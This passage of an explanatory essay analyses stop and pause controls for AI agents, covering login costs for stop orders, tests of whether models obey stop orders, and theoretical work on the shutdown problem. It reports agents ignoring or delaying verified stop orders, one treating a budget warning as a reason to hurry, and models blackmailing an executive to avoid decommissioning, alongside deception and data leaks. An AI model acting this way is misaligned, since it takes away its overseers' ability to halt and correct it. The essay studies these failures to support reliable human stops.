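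A computer can verify a signature in a fraction of a second, but a person takes longer to find a phone, remember a password or answer a security call. If Ines needs two minutes to log in to pause her agent, and the agent takes four actions a minute, it completes eight more before she can stop it. If one action in 20 is an irreversible payment of $500, the delay costs her an average of $200 per emergency, or $400 a year if she has two. Suppose that without the login, pranksters would pause the agent ten times a year, costing her $20 of lost work each time. The login would then save her $200 a year but cost her $400.

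The login is worth requiring for an order to delete the agent's records. If a forged order would succeed once every ten years without the login and cost $5,000 to repair, the login prevents an average of $500 of harm a year. The delay does almost no harm, because deleting records can wait two minutes. In the Discord case, too, the impostor did more damage by having files deleted and gaining administrative access than a pause would have done. A temporary pause can therefore have a weaker identity check than deleting records, changing the owner or resuming work.

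But even false alarms that each do little harm can add up. Perez reports that the British train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. An app could let a person pause the agent once without logging in, then require a login if they keep pausing it.

### Do current models stop when told?

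An authenticated stop order works only if the agent obeys it. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks and 50 recorded sessions with software developers. They inserted stop orders in six wordings at ten points in each task or session, which made 63,000 trials across the seven models. With the signature check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

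Gemini, Grok, GPT and Fable failed in at most 1.1% of cases in either standard test, and never in the developer sessions. Qwen failed in 18.2% of the developer sessions when the order was simply to stop now and not continue. At that rate, if a deployer sent the order to 500 customers' agents, about 91 would keep going.

In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the order was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain them all. Some models put off stopping to finish their work. Kimi verified one order but delayed because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". When another order to stop came with a warning that the budget was nearly used up, Kimi treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Allowing an orderly stop with no time limit would give such a model an excuse to continue.

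In the standard tests, most of the models that failed to stop issued another command without announcing a refusal. A provider that looks only for refusals would miss these failures, so it should check whether the agent is still doing anything.

These tests measure whether a model agrees to stop, which matters only if stopping it requires its agreement. Perez points out that a model's refusal has no effect if the program running it stops carrying out its requests. When Summer Yue's agent ignored her messages, she needed a way to stop it that didn't require its agreement.

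Research on more general misbehaviour suggests that resistance to shutdown isn't the main problem in everyday work. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic scenarios without harmful instructions. When the scenario gave them a motive to resist shutdown, the agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking data, 15.8% of the time. The average across all motives was 20.9%, and the highest rate was 26.0%, for the motive of saving effort. These figures count risky actions, as judged by another AI model, not refused stop orders. The scenarios were also designed to tempt the agents, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

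Artificial dilemmas can produce far higher rates. Perez describes an Anthropic study in which leading models faced decommissioning at a simulated company and blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. In the scenarios that Chen and colleagues used, blackmail occurred only 0.3% of the time. The Anthropic study shows what models can do under extreme pressure, but the 0.3% rate is a better guide to how often Ines should expect blackmail.

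The theoretical worry is that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent can also have other goals, including respect for what people want, which may outweigh this reason. A catastrophe would also thwart many of the agent's own goals, so the theory needs stronger assumptions to predict that an agent would resist shutdown to cause one. Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence for that prediction too limited. These criticisms are fair, but a developer still has reason to want a stop that works every time, because an agent can make smaller errors such as paying the wrong merchant.

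### Should the agent judge whether a stop is wise?

Some stops are mistakes, and The Off-Switch Game shows when a system should overrule a fallible human. But a faulty agent is also likely to think a stop is a mistake, so an agent that overrules stops it judges mistaken may not be safer than one that always obeys.

Suppose one agent in 100 has a serious fault. A sound agent objects to 1% of stop orders, always correctly, while a faulty one objects to 90%. Out of 10,000 orders spread evenly across agents, sound agents object to 99 and faulty ones to 90, so nearly half of all objections come from faulty agents. If people can't tell the two apart, they should enforce the stop whenever letting a faulty agent continue would do more than about 1.1 times as much harm as halting a sound one. The agent can still explain its objection, for instance that a database is halfway through a switch, as long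 as a person decides what to do.

Rewarding an agent for obeying a stop may not be enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models an agent that adds the value of obeying a stop to the value of its tasks. If obeying is worth 100 and paying each invoice is worth 10, an agent with 5 invoices left stops, because finishing them is worth only 50. With 20 left, it carries on, because finishing them is worth 200. Any finite reward fails if the list of tasks is long enough. An infinite reward also fails, because every plan that obeys is then worth infinity, and the agent can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

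The proposed solution is to rank plans the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares whether each plan obeys the shutdown instruction, and compares how well the plans do the tasks only when they tie. Paying more invoices can then never outweigh an instruction to stop, but the agent can still choose the best way to pay them when nobody has told it to stop.

The agent should also prefer being off only when someone has ordered it off, or it would switch itself off to satisfy the rule. Thorstad illustrates this conditional preference with a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

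Absolute rules often have absurd results. As Benavoli and colleagues note, an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, because any trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider an instruction to stop easier to handle because it is fairly clear. But stopping works only if the surroundings can reach a safe state, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. If an agent controls a chemical plant, the rule requires the plant's owner to have an orderly shutdown ready.

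Forged orders bring back some of the uncertainty. An agent that puts obeying genuine stops above everything else would give up any amount of work to avoid the slightest chance of missing one, so it might spend all day checking for messages. The program around it can prevent this by deciding whether a valid order exists and telling the agent. Today's language models also don't choose by comparing scores in a formula like this one, so the proof shows what developers should aim for but not how to train a model to do it.

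The most serious objection to giving a stop order absolute priority is that the person giving it may be wrong or malicious. An agent that puts stopping above every other goal would obey an owner who halts it just as it is reporting a gas leak. But a stop only makes the agent do nothing, so a bad stop is usually less dangerous than an order to do something harmful. An agent can therefore accept every valid stop and still refuse to help its owner commit fraud. Doing nothing becomes dangerous when people depend on the agent, so they need another way to report the leak.

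Thorstad also objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform worse. This is a reason to prefer building the stop into the surrounding program where possible, since that doesn't require changing how the model weighs its tasks.

### Can a system be too reliable to need a stop?

As agents become more reliable, letting customers stop them can seem to cost more than it saves. For example, a deployer's agents might run 10,000 sessions a year, of which one in 1,000 goes badly wrong and would cost the customer $2,000. Customers stop half of these in time, which saves $10,000. They also stop about 100 good sessions by mistake, which costs $5 each, or $500. If the agents become 100 times more reliable but customers make as many mistakes, stopping saves only $100 a year and still costs $500.

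Including the risk of a shared fault reverses that result. If a bad update has a 1% chance each year of ruining 1,000 sessions, and customers again stop half of them in time, the stop saves another $10,000 a year on average. The deployer might not see that risk in its records until the update arrives. The flaw behind the Qantas accident was in software that Airbus developed in 1991 and 1992, and peer review, a safety assessment and testing had all missed it.

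Designers can usually make mistaken stops cheaper, too. If a customer can resume a paused session where it left off, at a cost of 50 cents instead of $5, the 100 mistakes cost $50 a year. The stop is then worth keeping even if there is no risk of a shared fault.

Some people still shouldn't be able to stop the system themselves. The toddler in the self-driving car can't judge when to stop it, and stopping in the middle of a motorway could kill the child. But the company that runs the car should be able to stop it safely at the roadside, and the child's parents should be able to tell the company to do so.
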